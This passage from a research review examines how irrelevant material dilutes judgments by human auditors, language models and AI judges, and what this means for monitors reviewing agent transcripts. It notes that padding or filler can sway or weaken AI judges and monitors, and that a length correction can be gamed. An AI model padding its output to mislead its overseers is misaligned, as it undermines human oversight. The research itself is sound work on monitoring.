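Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of seemingly irrelevant audit evidence in judgment*, tested whether irrelevant material affects auditors' judgments. As Perry (2015) describes the method in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, auditors read about an event that changed a client's exposure to fraud, along with work papers that had no bearing on it, and estimated how much the risk had changed. They also rated such events without the work papers. They estimated smaller changes with the work papers than without them. When the event had raised the risk, favourable or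 unfavourable papers reduced the estimated change more than neutral ones did.

Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, told some auditors that their answers would stay anonymous and others that they might have to defend them to a panel of experienced auditors. According to Perry, irrelevant information lowered both groups' estimates of fraud risk, and accountability did not make the drop larger. Accountable auditors did give higher estimates overall. Higher estimates would catch more fraud and cause more false alarms, but a client whose file happens to contain irrelevant material would still have an unfair advantage.

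*The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing* (Glover, 1997) also found that accountability made no difference to dilution. However, *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) found that accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was. The participants in the 2006 study were internal auditors, who examine the organisation that employs them.

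The student experiment and the two audit studies from 1997 may conflict because participants expected to explain different things. Tetlock and Boettger's interviews were supposed to explore what types of information people use, which gave students a reason to find a use for every fact. An argument based on trivia would probably not impress a panel of experienced auditors. Another possible explanation is that auditors are used to having superiors review their work, so a promise of anonymity may not change how they think. If the first explanation is right, asking an overseer to account for everything in a transcript would be riskier than asking which steps support the verdict.

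### Deadlines and workload

In Glover's study, auditors read eight short files and judged the risk that a client had misstated how much its customers owed. They then judged a long file that repeated the evidence from one of the short files and added material about other parts of the audit. The irrelevant material made their judgments less extreme, but it had less effect on auditors who were short of time. Glover suggested that these auditors filtered out what they didn't need.

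Hurrying has drawbacks that this experiment was not designed to measure. Perry reviews several studies in which time pressure made auditors less effective. In one of them, by Braun (2000), auditors mainly had to record evidence of errors in a company's inventory, but were also supposed to notice signs of fraud. Those under time pressure did as well as others on the main task but were worse at noticing signs of fraud. Narrowing attention helps readers ignore irrelevant material only if they already know what matters. A deadline might therefore help a monitor checking for one specific violation, but make a monitor looking for any kind of misconduct miss something unexpected.

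Perry also tested a heavy workload. The 149 participants were accountants, auditors and other finance professionals, all told to work quickly. The heavy-workload group judged twelve short files before their first long one, and the other group judged four. For two of the three fictional clients, irrelevant material changed the ratings more in the heavy-workload group, by 1.17 points against 0.82 and by 1.33 against 0.87 on a nine-point scale. The groups showed no real difference for the third client. Perry counted changes in either direction, so erratic answers from tired participants would also look like more dilution.

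Perry explains the difference between deadlines and workload by proposing that moderate stress improves performance and greater stress harms it. This could be true, but neither experiment measured stress, so the theory can fit either result after the fact.

### Experience

Shelton (1999), in *The effect of experience on the use of irrelevant evidence in auditor judgment*, compared managers and partners with seniors, who rank below them. Each auditor read one file, with or without irrelevant information, and assessed whether the company could stay in business. Irrelevant information diluted the seniors' assessments but did not significantly affect those of the managers and partners.

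This is the most encouraging result for professional overseers, but it may not apply to every kind of judgment. Auditors eventually learn whether a company went bankrupt, but they get no feedback on fraud that nobody detects. Someone reviewing transcripts for hidden misconduct would have the same problem.

Giordano and Victoravich (2024), in *Not just the facts*, asked 157 internal auditors to assess a risk at a company. Some read that its chief information officer was gregarious, some that the officer was introverted, and some read nothing about the officer's personality. Those who read about a gregarious officer rated the risk as less severe than the other two groups did. The common stereotype of a chief information officer is introverted, so the result fits the idea that irrelevant details weaken a judgment when they make someone fit a stereotype less closely. Giordano (2023), in *The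 Effect of Nondiagnostic Information on Internal Auditor Skepticism*, reports that the effect held regardless of the auditors' experience, gender or professional certification. An AI agent's tone could affect a reviewer in a similar way, though one sentence about personality is very different from thousands of lines of routine output.

### Asking for frequencies

Some psychologists argue that people reason better about counts, such as 10 clients in 1,000, than about percentages. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) tests whether using counts also reduces dilution.

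Participants learned that 1% of an audit firm's clients commit fraud. A fraud profile matches 79% of the fraudulent clients and 9.6% of the honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a client that matches the profile has a 7.7% chance of being fraudulent. Participants then read three warning signs, including that the client's accounting staff had tried to limit the auditors' access to information. Half gave the probability that the client was fraudulent. The other half saw the statistics as counts and estimated how many of 100 such clients were fraudulent. Everyone then read three more facts and answered again.

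The first experiment analysed the answers of 108 graduate auditing students, 70 of whom were practising auditors. The extra facts came from a list that seven experienced audit managers had rated. The second experiment had 110 participants, including 82 practising auditors, and used facts with a much weaker connection to fraud. The favourable ones included a fall in the client's property taxes and research into recycling. The table shows the average estimates of fraud risk before and after the extra facts, in percent or clients per 100.

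| Extra facts | Probability question | Frequency question |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, favourable | 69.7 → 44.3 | 25.7 → 17.4 |
| Experiment 1, neutral | 47.7 → 42.5 | 29.2 → 20.9 |
| Experiment 1, unfavourable | 62.4 → 62.4 | 42.4 → 47.5 |
| Experiment 2, favourable | 68.5 → 69.4 | 45.8 → 45.3 |
| Experiment 2, unfavourable | 63.3 → 64.5 | 59.9 → 62.1 |

In the first experiment, favourable facts lowered the estimate by 25 points when auditors gave probabilities and by 8 when they gave frequencies. Eilifsen and colleagues conclude that answering in frequencies reduces dilution, mainly when the irrelevant evidence is favourable, but does not remove it. This matters because a client committing fraud is likely to offer the auditor favourable information.

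The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the frequency group started from a much lower estimate, which had less room to fall. Both groups' estimates fell by about a third. Converting the averages to odds gives a fairer comparison. Auditors treated the favourable facts as if they had a likelihood ratio of about 0.35 when they gave probabilities, and about 0.61 when they gave frequencies. The second figure is closer to 1, the correct ratio for irrelevant facts, but still well below it.

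The facts may not have been irrelevant. The managers had judged whether each fact pointed to fraud, and "no" is also the right answer for a fact that points to honesty. One of the favourable facts was that management investigates and documents breaches of the company's controls. If honest companies do this more often, auditors were right to lower their estimates. One of the supposedly nondiagnostic unfavourable facts was that management had tried to justify improper accounting, which four of the seven experts had counted as a sign of fraud.

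It is also unclear whether the lower estimates were less accurate. If the initial probability of fraud is 7.7%, an estimate of 70% is correct only if the three warning signs together are about 28 times as common among fraudulent clients as among honest ones. For an estimate of 44%, they must be between 9 and 10 times as common. Nobody knows the true ratio, so the auditors may have been correcting an initial overreaction.

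The second experiment is a better test of filler, and no average moved by much more than two points. Of the two favourable groups, only the frequency group's estimates fell, and by half a point. Eilifsen and colleagues count the small difference between these groups as further evidence that frequencies reduce dilution, but the probability group showed no dilution to reduce.

The near absence of dilution may be due to the layout. Participants gave an estimate before they saw the irrelevant facts on a separate page. Hoffman and Patton, whose study supplied these facts, found dilution when relevant and irrelevant information appeared together in a single file, as they do in a transcript. Recognising the facts as irrelevant does not fully explain the result, since only 23 of the 110 participants rated all three that way. Experience made no significant difference in either experiment, even though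 the practising auditors in the second had worked for more than eight years on average.

### Checklists and written guidance

Wood (2012), in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, tested a checklist meant to direct auditors to the evidence that matters. The participants, 140 seniors from four large accounting firms, read about a fictional publisher of college textbooks and rated its fraud risk from 0 to 9. Half filled in the checklist, which listed risk factors drawn from an auditing standard. Half read a version of the file with six irrelevant facts scattered through it, such as that the company had eliminated one of its 11 holidays. Wood also varied whether the file suggested a high or low risk of fraud.

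Irrelevant facts lowered the average rating by 0.63 points among auditors with the checklist and raised it by 0.15 among those without it. Wood argues that a checklist gives auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company, so they count anything that doesn't match it as a sign of innocence.

The evidence is fragile, because each of the eight groups had only 15 to 20 auditors and the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.040). The unaided auditors also showed no dilution, unlike those in Hackenbrack's and Hoffman and Patton's studies. The averages for the high-risk company suggest a less alarming reading. Without irrelevant facts, auditors with the checklist rated the company 7.00 and those without it 6.07. With irrelevant facts, the ratings were 6.50 and 6.60. The irrelevant facts therefore removed the extra suspicion the checklist had produced, but left auditors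 who used it about as suspicious as those who did not.

Aids that combine the evidence for the auditor may work better than checklists. Perry cites a 1997 study by Eining and colleagues in which auditors assessed the risk of management fraud. Those who used an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, performed best, followed by those who used a statistical model, and then those who had a checklist or no aid. In Perry's own experiment, adding a page from the relevant auditing standards to some of the long files had no significant effect on dilution.

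### Telling risky clients from safe ones

Most of these results concern clients who deserve suspicion. Perry also included a low-risk client, so the study can show whether irrelevant material makes auditors more lenient or worse at distinguishing risky clients from safe ones. Adding material about inventory, payroll and other parts of the audit lowered the average risk rating of one high-risk client from 6.23 to 5.69 and of the other from 6.09 to 5.87, but raised that of the low-risk client from 2.07 to 2.96. Participants therefore distinguished less sharply between the high-risk clients and the low-risk one, rather than becoming more lenient towards all three.

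The irrelevant material substantially reduced sensitivity, meaning how well the ratings separated high-risk clients from the low-risk one. Dividing the gap between the ratings of the first high-risk client and the low-risk client by the typical spread of ratings gives a rough equivalent of d′, which fell from about 2.9 to 1.6. With the second high-risk client, it fell from about 2.6 to 1.8. If the material had only pulled every rating towards the middle, the ratings would also have become less spread out, and a new threshold could have restored the original performance. But only the second high-risk client's ratings became less spread out. The first one's were about as spread out as before, and the low-risk client's became more spread out.

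The irrelevant material may not have caused all of that loss. Everyone rated the short file first and the long one later, so boredom or haste could have made the second set of ratings less careful. The low-risk client's ratings also started near the bottom of the scale, so careless answers would mostly raise them. Only about 28% of participants were working auditors, although their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. Perry had no comparison group that rated the same short file twice, which would have shown how much ratings change without any filler.

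## How irrelevant text interferes with reading and reasoning in language models

Irrelevant text can impair language models, even though they don't get bored or hurried as human raters do. They process text by taking weighted averages of what they have already read, and even irrelevant tokens get some of the weight. Experiments since 2023 have measured the effect, mostly on tasks with a known answer, such as maths problems and questions about documents, rather than on judging or monitoring. The drop in accuracy ranged from zero to most of a model's original accuracy, depending mainly on the kind of irrelevant text.

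### How attention divides up weight

A model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

A head first computes three new lists from each token, which researchers call the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query represents the information that would be useful at that point in the text, the key represents the kind of information the token has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The head then compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, which gives each earlier token a score. Next, it converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula called softmax:

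share of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens).

Finally, it multiplies each token's value by its share, adds up the results and passes the total on.

Suppose one token is relevant and N others are filler, and the relevant token's score exceeds each filler token's score by 8. Its share is then

e^8 / (e^8 + N).

Since e^8 is about 2,981, the relevant token carries as much weight as 2,981 filler tokens. That is enough to outweigh the filler in a short text but not in a long one. The table's last column gives the lead the relevant token would need to hold 75% of the total weight.

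| Filler tokens | Share with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a 75% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |

Each of the 100,000 filler tokens takes little weight, but together they take 97% of it. The lead needed to hold a share p of the weight against N filler tokens is ln N + ln(p / (1 − p)), so it rises by about 2.3 each time the amount of filler grows tenfold. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the lead needed to guarantee a fixed share against the worst competing tokens grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

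The output of an attention head is a weighted average, like the judgment in the averaging model of human dilution. Softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so filler is always part of the average, though its weight can be close to zero. The resemblance is only mathematical, because a head produces a list of numbers inside the model, not a judgment.

Text that resembles the evidence competes with it for attention far more strongly than unrelated text does. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*, measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as it answered questions from long collections of passages. The passage with the answer scored roughly 7 to 10 higher than repetitive filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue"), but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic. If a relevant token scores 2.5 higher than its competitors, a hundred of them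 cut its share of attention to 11%, whereas if it scores 8 higher, it would take about 24,000.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation covers one relevant token and one head. Evidence usually takes up several tokens, and their shares add up. Ten relevant tokens with a lead of 8 would together receive 23% of the weight against 100,000 filler tokens. A model also has many heads, and only a few of them may need to attend to the evidence. Gao and colleagues attribute the retrieval of relevant passages to about 1–2% of heads. Training can teach a model to give relevant tokens larger leads, and later layers may learn to discount the uninformative background that filler contributes.

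Irrelevant material may also do more harm in models with many layers. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *TESTHALLVQA*, argue that it contaminates a model's representations a little more in each layer. If each layer preserved 99% of the relevant information, 40 layers would preserve only 67%. But their derivation is approximate, and it assumes that every layer loses the same fraction and none recovers anything. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so filler can't contaminate evidence that comes before it, and the model can draw on that evidence again in any layer.

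Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the theory against models' behaviour. Liu gave five small open models texts containing a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", then asked for the code. Across 126,473 trials with up to 2,048 tokens, the statement's share of attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text lowered the probability of the correct answer, while the length of the text explained only 2–8%. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance held up until the share fell to about 35%, then worsened quickly. The same model was right 96–100% of the time even with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words. Liu did not alter the attention shares directly, so the correlation doesn't prove that a low share caused the errors.

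### Length

Adding text to a prompt makes it longer, may change where the evidence appears, and may introduce text that resembles the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length by putting all the necessary information at the start of the prompt, then padding, then the question. With 30,000 tokens of essay text as padding, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

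Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another version, they masked the padding, meaning they blocked the model's attention from reaching it, so that the padding only increased the distance between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell by 19.6 points on grade-school maths and by 50 points on adding three numbers from a list of fifty. Mistral-7B lost 15.1 and 34 points on the same tasks.

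Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were affected much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, their score changes on four tasks ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 6.2. Claude reportedly lost 67.6 points on the general-knowledge test, but Du and colleagues also report identical scores for Claude at every length on two unrelated tasks, so its results may contain a copying error.

Liu disputes the evidence from masking. Models track the order of tokens by numbering them, and masking leaves a long gap in the numbering, which never happens in training. In the secret-code task, 32,000 tokens of masked filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Blank spaces may be just as unnatural. On the general-knowledge test, the same model scored 59.1% with no padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% when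 Liu masked the filler, and 36.0% with blank spaces.

These results weaken the case that length alone does harm, but they don't refute it. Du and colleagues' essays were ordinary visible text, and they generally did more harm than the blank spaces. Liu's test of visible filler on general-knowledge questions covered only one small model and stopped at about 4,000 tokens. Neutral text seems to have little effect on whether models can find a stated fact, at least up to 32,000 tokens, but it may still impair their reasoning from that fact.

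Gao and colleagues have separate evidence that the amount of text matters. They started with about 131,000 tokens of encyclopedia passages. About 26,000 tokens came from passages that shared the question's topic but lacked the answer, and most of the rest came from random passages. Removing only random passages until 47,000 tokens remained improved accuracy about as much as removing on-topic passages from a collection with the opposite mix. If on-topic passages take nearly all the attention that the evidence loses, removing random passages should have made little difference. However, random encyclopedia passages may draw more attention away from the evidence than the repetitive filler in the measurements above.

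### Position and arrangement

The best-known finding on how the position of information affects models comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which Lou and Shin (2026) summarise in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input, and performed substantially worse when it was in the middle. This happened even with models trained specifically for long inputs.

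Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when the evidence is well placed. Du and colleagues moved the evidence to the end of the prompt, directly before the question, and put 30,000 blank spaces in front of it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Liu's objection to blank spaces applies here too.

Lou and Shin tested whether the arrangement of filler around the evidence matters. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. The filler described beautiful scenery and contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms. In one version, a block of 10 or 30 scenery sentences came before the question and a block of the same size came after it. In the other, two scenery sentences separated each sentence of the question and each answer choice from the next. Lou and Shin report that accuracy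 generally fell in both versions and that the models' ranking changed.

The version with scattered filler is closer to an agent's transcript, where the relevant steps are separated, like the halves of Hotaling and colleagues' split faces. But the test on legal questions is too small to show how much scattering matters. With 100 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the changes in ranking could easily be due to chance. Lou and Shin also removed the line breaks from the padded prompts, which by itself may have made the questions harder to follow.

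### Text that resembles the evidence

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit Shi and colleagues (2023) with first showing that a single irrelevant sentence can noticeably reduce a language model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems. The 2023 study did not vary the number of distractors, so Yang and colleagues built a benchmark that does.

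Yang and colleagues tested six models on arithmetic problems about quantities such as the number of supermarkets on a campus. For example, one site may have three supermarkets and another may have one more. A program first fixes the chain of steps that leads to the answer, then adds distractors, which are quantities that look the same but play no part in it. The models were tested with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each condition. On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step correct in 43% of its solutions with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

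Final answers were less affected than this strict measure suggests. Yang and colleagues also found that distractors did more harm on problems with more steps, and they describe this effect with a power law. Their exponent for Grok on five-step problems implies almost four times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one, but the actual error rate rose only from 57% to 81%, so the exponent can't hold over the whole range. Adding distractors also made the problems longer, but the problems were still short enough that length is unlikely to explain the extra errors.

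*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of resemblance from the effect of length in much longer texts. Models answered 270 questions about 85 documents, given either the source document alone or the source with two or four others, each 10 to 40 pages long. The extra documents either shared the source's topic but lacked the answer, or were chosen at random from the sets for other questions. Four extra documents roughly tripled the amount of text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

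| Model | Source alone | 2 random | 2 on topic | 4 random | 4 on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Luo and colleagues compared the conditions question by question and found that gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower with two on-topic documents than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower with four, or about 8 and 11 questions. The difference was statistically significant when they pooled the two comparisons (p = 0.016). But they based their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied enough to reveal a small effect, which also makes a chance finding more likely. The on-topic sets also contained slightly more text. Gemini showed no clear pattern, and Grok's score fell significantly only between the source alone and four on-topic documents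 (p = 0.026).

The small size of these losses is more striking, since tripling the text never reduced a model's accuracy by more than 6.2 points. These three models are newer than the others in this section, though none is among the strongest available in late 2026. They handled long irrelevant documents much better than the small open models handled padding.

The first few distractors may cause most of the harm. Gao and colleagues kept the text at 128,000 tokens and replaced increasing proportions of repetitive filler with on-topic passages that lacked the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, replacing the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss in performance, rather than the 10% expected if every passage did equal harm. The model's attention scores may explain this. At the average difference they measured, each on-topic token gets about 340 times the weight of a filler token,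 so when 10% of the surrounding text is on topic, it already gets about 97% of the attention that goes to irrelevant passages. Removing most of the distractors from a record may therefore help little if a few remain.

Liu reports even larger effects, but from a different kind of text. Some of the added statements gave a rival code for the same object, such as a second code for the river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% without a rival and 25–52% with at least one. Statements about other objects made very little difference, despite having the same wording. However, a rival statement is contradictory evidence rather than filler, and nothing in the text showed which code was right. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess, which made much of the loss unavoidable, but the models did worse than such a reader would have. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one rival cut the probability of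 the correct answer to about a quarter of its former level, compared with half for a perfect reader. Five rivals cut it to about 4%, compared with 17%.

Plainly irrelevant text can hurt performance, even in larger models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added material to 11 sets of tasks, including science questions, competition maths and simulated customer service. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 without additions, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random conversation and 48.0 with a distractor that another model had written for the specific question. These are harmonic means, which give low scores extra influence. The ordinary averages are 80, 74, 67 and 57.

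The damage varied widely with the task and the type of distractor. The purpose-written distractors lowered Gemini's score from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths, but from 74.8 to 25.2 on retail customer service. Random conversations lowered the customer-service score to 40.0, while random documents lowered it only to 70.4. One possible reason is that conversations contain requests, which a model may confuse with its own instructions. If so, agent transcripts could cause similar trouble, since they contain many instructions meant for someone else.

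### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives them a chance to ignore irrelevant material, but also more opportunity to use it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with trivial counting questions whose answer was always two. A typical prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added one to five distractors (misleading statements about probability or pieces of computer code), and asked how many fruits there were.

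Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% on prompts with misleading maths and about 80% on those with code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the maths prompts and improved on the code prompts when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Gema and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found that models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students similarly tried to use the irrelevant details about Robert's tennis and love life.

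With five misleading statements, DeepSeek R1 showed the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. This happened only when the researchers did not set a reasoning budget, so the longer reasoning may have been a result of the model's confusion rather than its cause. The same uncertainty applies to Lee and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy when distractors were present. The result for Claude is stronger evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because it appeared both with and without a set budget. However, Gema and colleagues found no such decline on ordinary maths benchmarks or on the problems with irrelevant sentences that Shi and colleagues created in 2023.

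Bansal and colleagues used tasks closer to monitoring. Models had to find a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, or one faulty transaction in a log of 25 to 500 operations. The fault stayed the same while the material around it grew. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fell sharply as the inputs got longer. Written reasoning helped on short inputs, but the benefit almost disappeared on the longest ones. The surrounding lines resembled the faulty one, so these tasks test the effects of length and distraction together.

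Their explanation is that each new token of reasoning gets its information through the same attention heads, so it can carry only as much of the evidence as its share of attention allows. If every token puts only 3% of its attention on the evidence, writing more tokens doesn't help until one attends to it more strongly. Bansal and colleagues instead briefly retrained the part of the model that computes queries, using the text in question, to widen the gap between the attention scores of relevant tokens and those of the rest. This improved Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on subsets of two long-text benchmarks.

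Reasoning can also help by making the problem shorter. Du and colleagues asked models to copy out the relevant information, then gave them a new prompt containing only that information and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essay padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on grade-school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which started higher, gained up to 4 points on document questions. In the counting tasks, by contrast, the distractors stayed in the prompt throughout, and longer reasoning meant more time spent on them.

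Models can also learn to resist distractors. Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on maths problems with many distractors. It got every step right on 78% of new problems of that kind, compared with 36% for a version trained on clean problems, and it did no worse on clean problems. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for both correct answers and identifying useful information. This raised its average score with purpose-written distractors from 24.6 to 33.4, while changing the prompt raised it only to 25.0.

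In nearly all of these tasks, the question specifies what to look for, so the model can copy out the relevant passage and discard the rest. A monitor looking for any kind of misconduct must first decide which steps matter, and it could discard the evidence along with the filler, much as the hurried auditors in Braun's study overlooked signs of fraud.

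## AI judges: credit for length and sensitivity to irrelevant text

Filler in a document can only hinder a model that is answering questions about it, but a model judging an answer may count filler in that answer as a merit. Experiments on AI judges have found both credit for filler and dilution, and some have found almost no effect.

### Credit for length

Researchers can test a judge for verbosity bias by asking it to compare an answer with a longer version that adds nothing useful. An unbiased judge should call it a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 such pairs, with the longer version about 2.8 times the length of the shorter one. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly negative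 for GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). With 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance.

Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off. All five judges preferred the complete answer 88–100% of the time, so they could all recognise extra text that mattered. Llama and the Gemini models also gave credit for extra text that didn't matter.

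Verbosity bias is the reverse of dilution, because the judge counts filler in favour of the answer that contains it. Someone defending a strong answer does better to leave filler out if the judge is prone to dilution and to add it if the judge has verbosity bias.

Judges may favour length because longer answers often are better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research concluding that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If good answers tend to be longer than bad ones, length is weak evidence of quality. It stops being evidence when writers pad their answers on purpose, but a judge that has learned the general pattern may keep favouring length. The same paper describes earlier studies in which GPT-4 judges preferred long answers even when those answers were wrong. It also reports that some reward models, which score a model's answers during training,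 gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text did not make them more helpful.

Results therefore depend on whether researchers add padding or compare answers that happen to differ in length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers, and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. It used one set of judging instructions and one fixed measure of length difference, and it warns that the result may not hold for other tasks. Its scores may not be on the same scale as Soumik's, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

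In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) found that 13 AI judges favoured longer explanations of code, while programmers who had asked chatbots for help with code favoured shorter ones. They used statistical models to estimate how much each feature of an answer influenced the judges' and programmers' choices. Because the researchers did not vary the length of the explanations, something else about the longer ones may have influenced the judges.

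AI judges can also give undeserved credit for formatting. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. If an experiment pads an answer with neatly organised sections, a preference for formatting could therefore look like a preference for length.

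### Correcting scores for length

If a judge's preference for length is predictable, researchers can estimate and subtract it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. The baseline model scores 50% against itself, but its score fell to 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

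The correction starts by fitting a formula to the judge's past choices:

P(model's answer wins) = logistic(Q + φ · tanh((Lm − Lb) / s) + D).

Q is the difference in general quality between the model and the baseline. Lm and Lb are the lengths of their answers, and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. φ measures how much length affects the judge's choices for that model, and D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns the total into a probability. The tanh function levels off at 1, so each further increase in length has less effect.

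Suppose two models are equally good, D is 0 and φ is 0.8 (an invented value). An answer that is one standard deviation longer than its rival then has a 65% chance of winning. At two standard deviations the chance is 68%, and no amount of padding can take it above 69%. To correct for length, the researchers remove the middle term:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic(Q + D) over all instructions.

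In this example the corrected rate is 50%, as it should be for equally good models. In the real data, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation is encouraging, but length also influences human voters, so a closer match with their votes does not prove that the bias is gone.

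The correction worked less well for some other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored between 9.4% and 23.2% before correction, depending on how much detail the researchers asked for, and between 21.6% and 33.8% after it. The gap shrank relative to the model's score but was still 12 points. Some of it may be justified, because asking for detail can produce useful content as well as padding.

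The formula uses only the number of characters or words, so it can't separate useful content from padding. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the correction may take away credit they earned. The formula also estimates an average over many answers, so it can't show whether padding decided a particular comparison, which is what matters in a single debate. And if padding helps some answers and weakens others, φ may come out near zero, and the formula would then correct almost nothing.

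The estimate also requires each model to write both short and long answers. If a model always writes long answers, no one can tell from its data how much of its success is due to length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this, so some of its corrected scores may be wrong.

A developer could also try to exploit the correction by having a model cut its answers short whenever it is doing badly. The model's losses would then coincide with its short answers, so the formula would attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score. Dubois and colleagues reduced this risk with a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the formula attribute poor results to quality first.

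### Adding text to a losing answer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested filler more directly in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They asked an AI judge to choose between two chatbot answers in pairs that people had already compared, then added text to the answer the judge had rejected and asked again. In one version, a model expanded the rejected answer with redundant sentences on the same topic. In the other, the researchers appended a short paragraph saying that the assistant loved pasta with homemade tomato sauce and liked trying desserts from different countries. The judge's instructions said not to let length influence the verdict.

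Zhang and colleagues measured how often the judge agreed with the human choice. They describe the added text as greatly reducing agreement, but most of the changes were small. Combining their results for different types of question, weighted by the number of comparisons, gives these approximate rates:

| Judge | No added text | Redundant sentences | Pasta paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
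| Mistral-7B | 52% | 51% | 52% |

Qwen's largest fall was on maths questions, from 66.5% to 58.2% with the pasta paragraph. The number of comparisons differed between versions, so a change in the mix of questions may explain part of these differences.

Agreement with people is a poor measure of how many verdicts changed, because padding that reverses a wrong verdict brings the judge into agreement with people. Suppose padding reverses 10% of verdicts, and right and wrong ones are equally likely to change. A judge that starts at 66% agreement loses 6.6 points and gains 3.4, a net loss of 3.2, which is close to Qwen's result. A judge that starts at 52% has a net loss of only 0.4 points. Mistral's agreement was so close to chance that it would barely have moved even if many verdicts had changed, so its steady score doesn't show that the filler had no effect on its verdicts.

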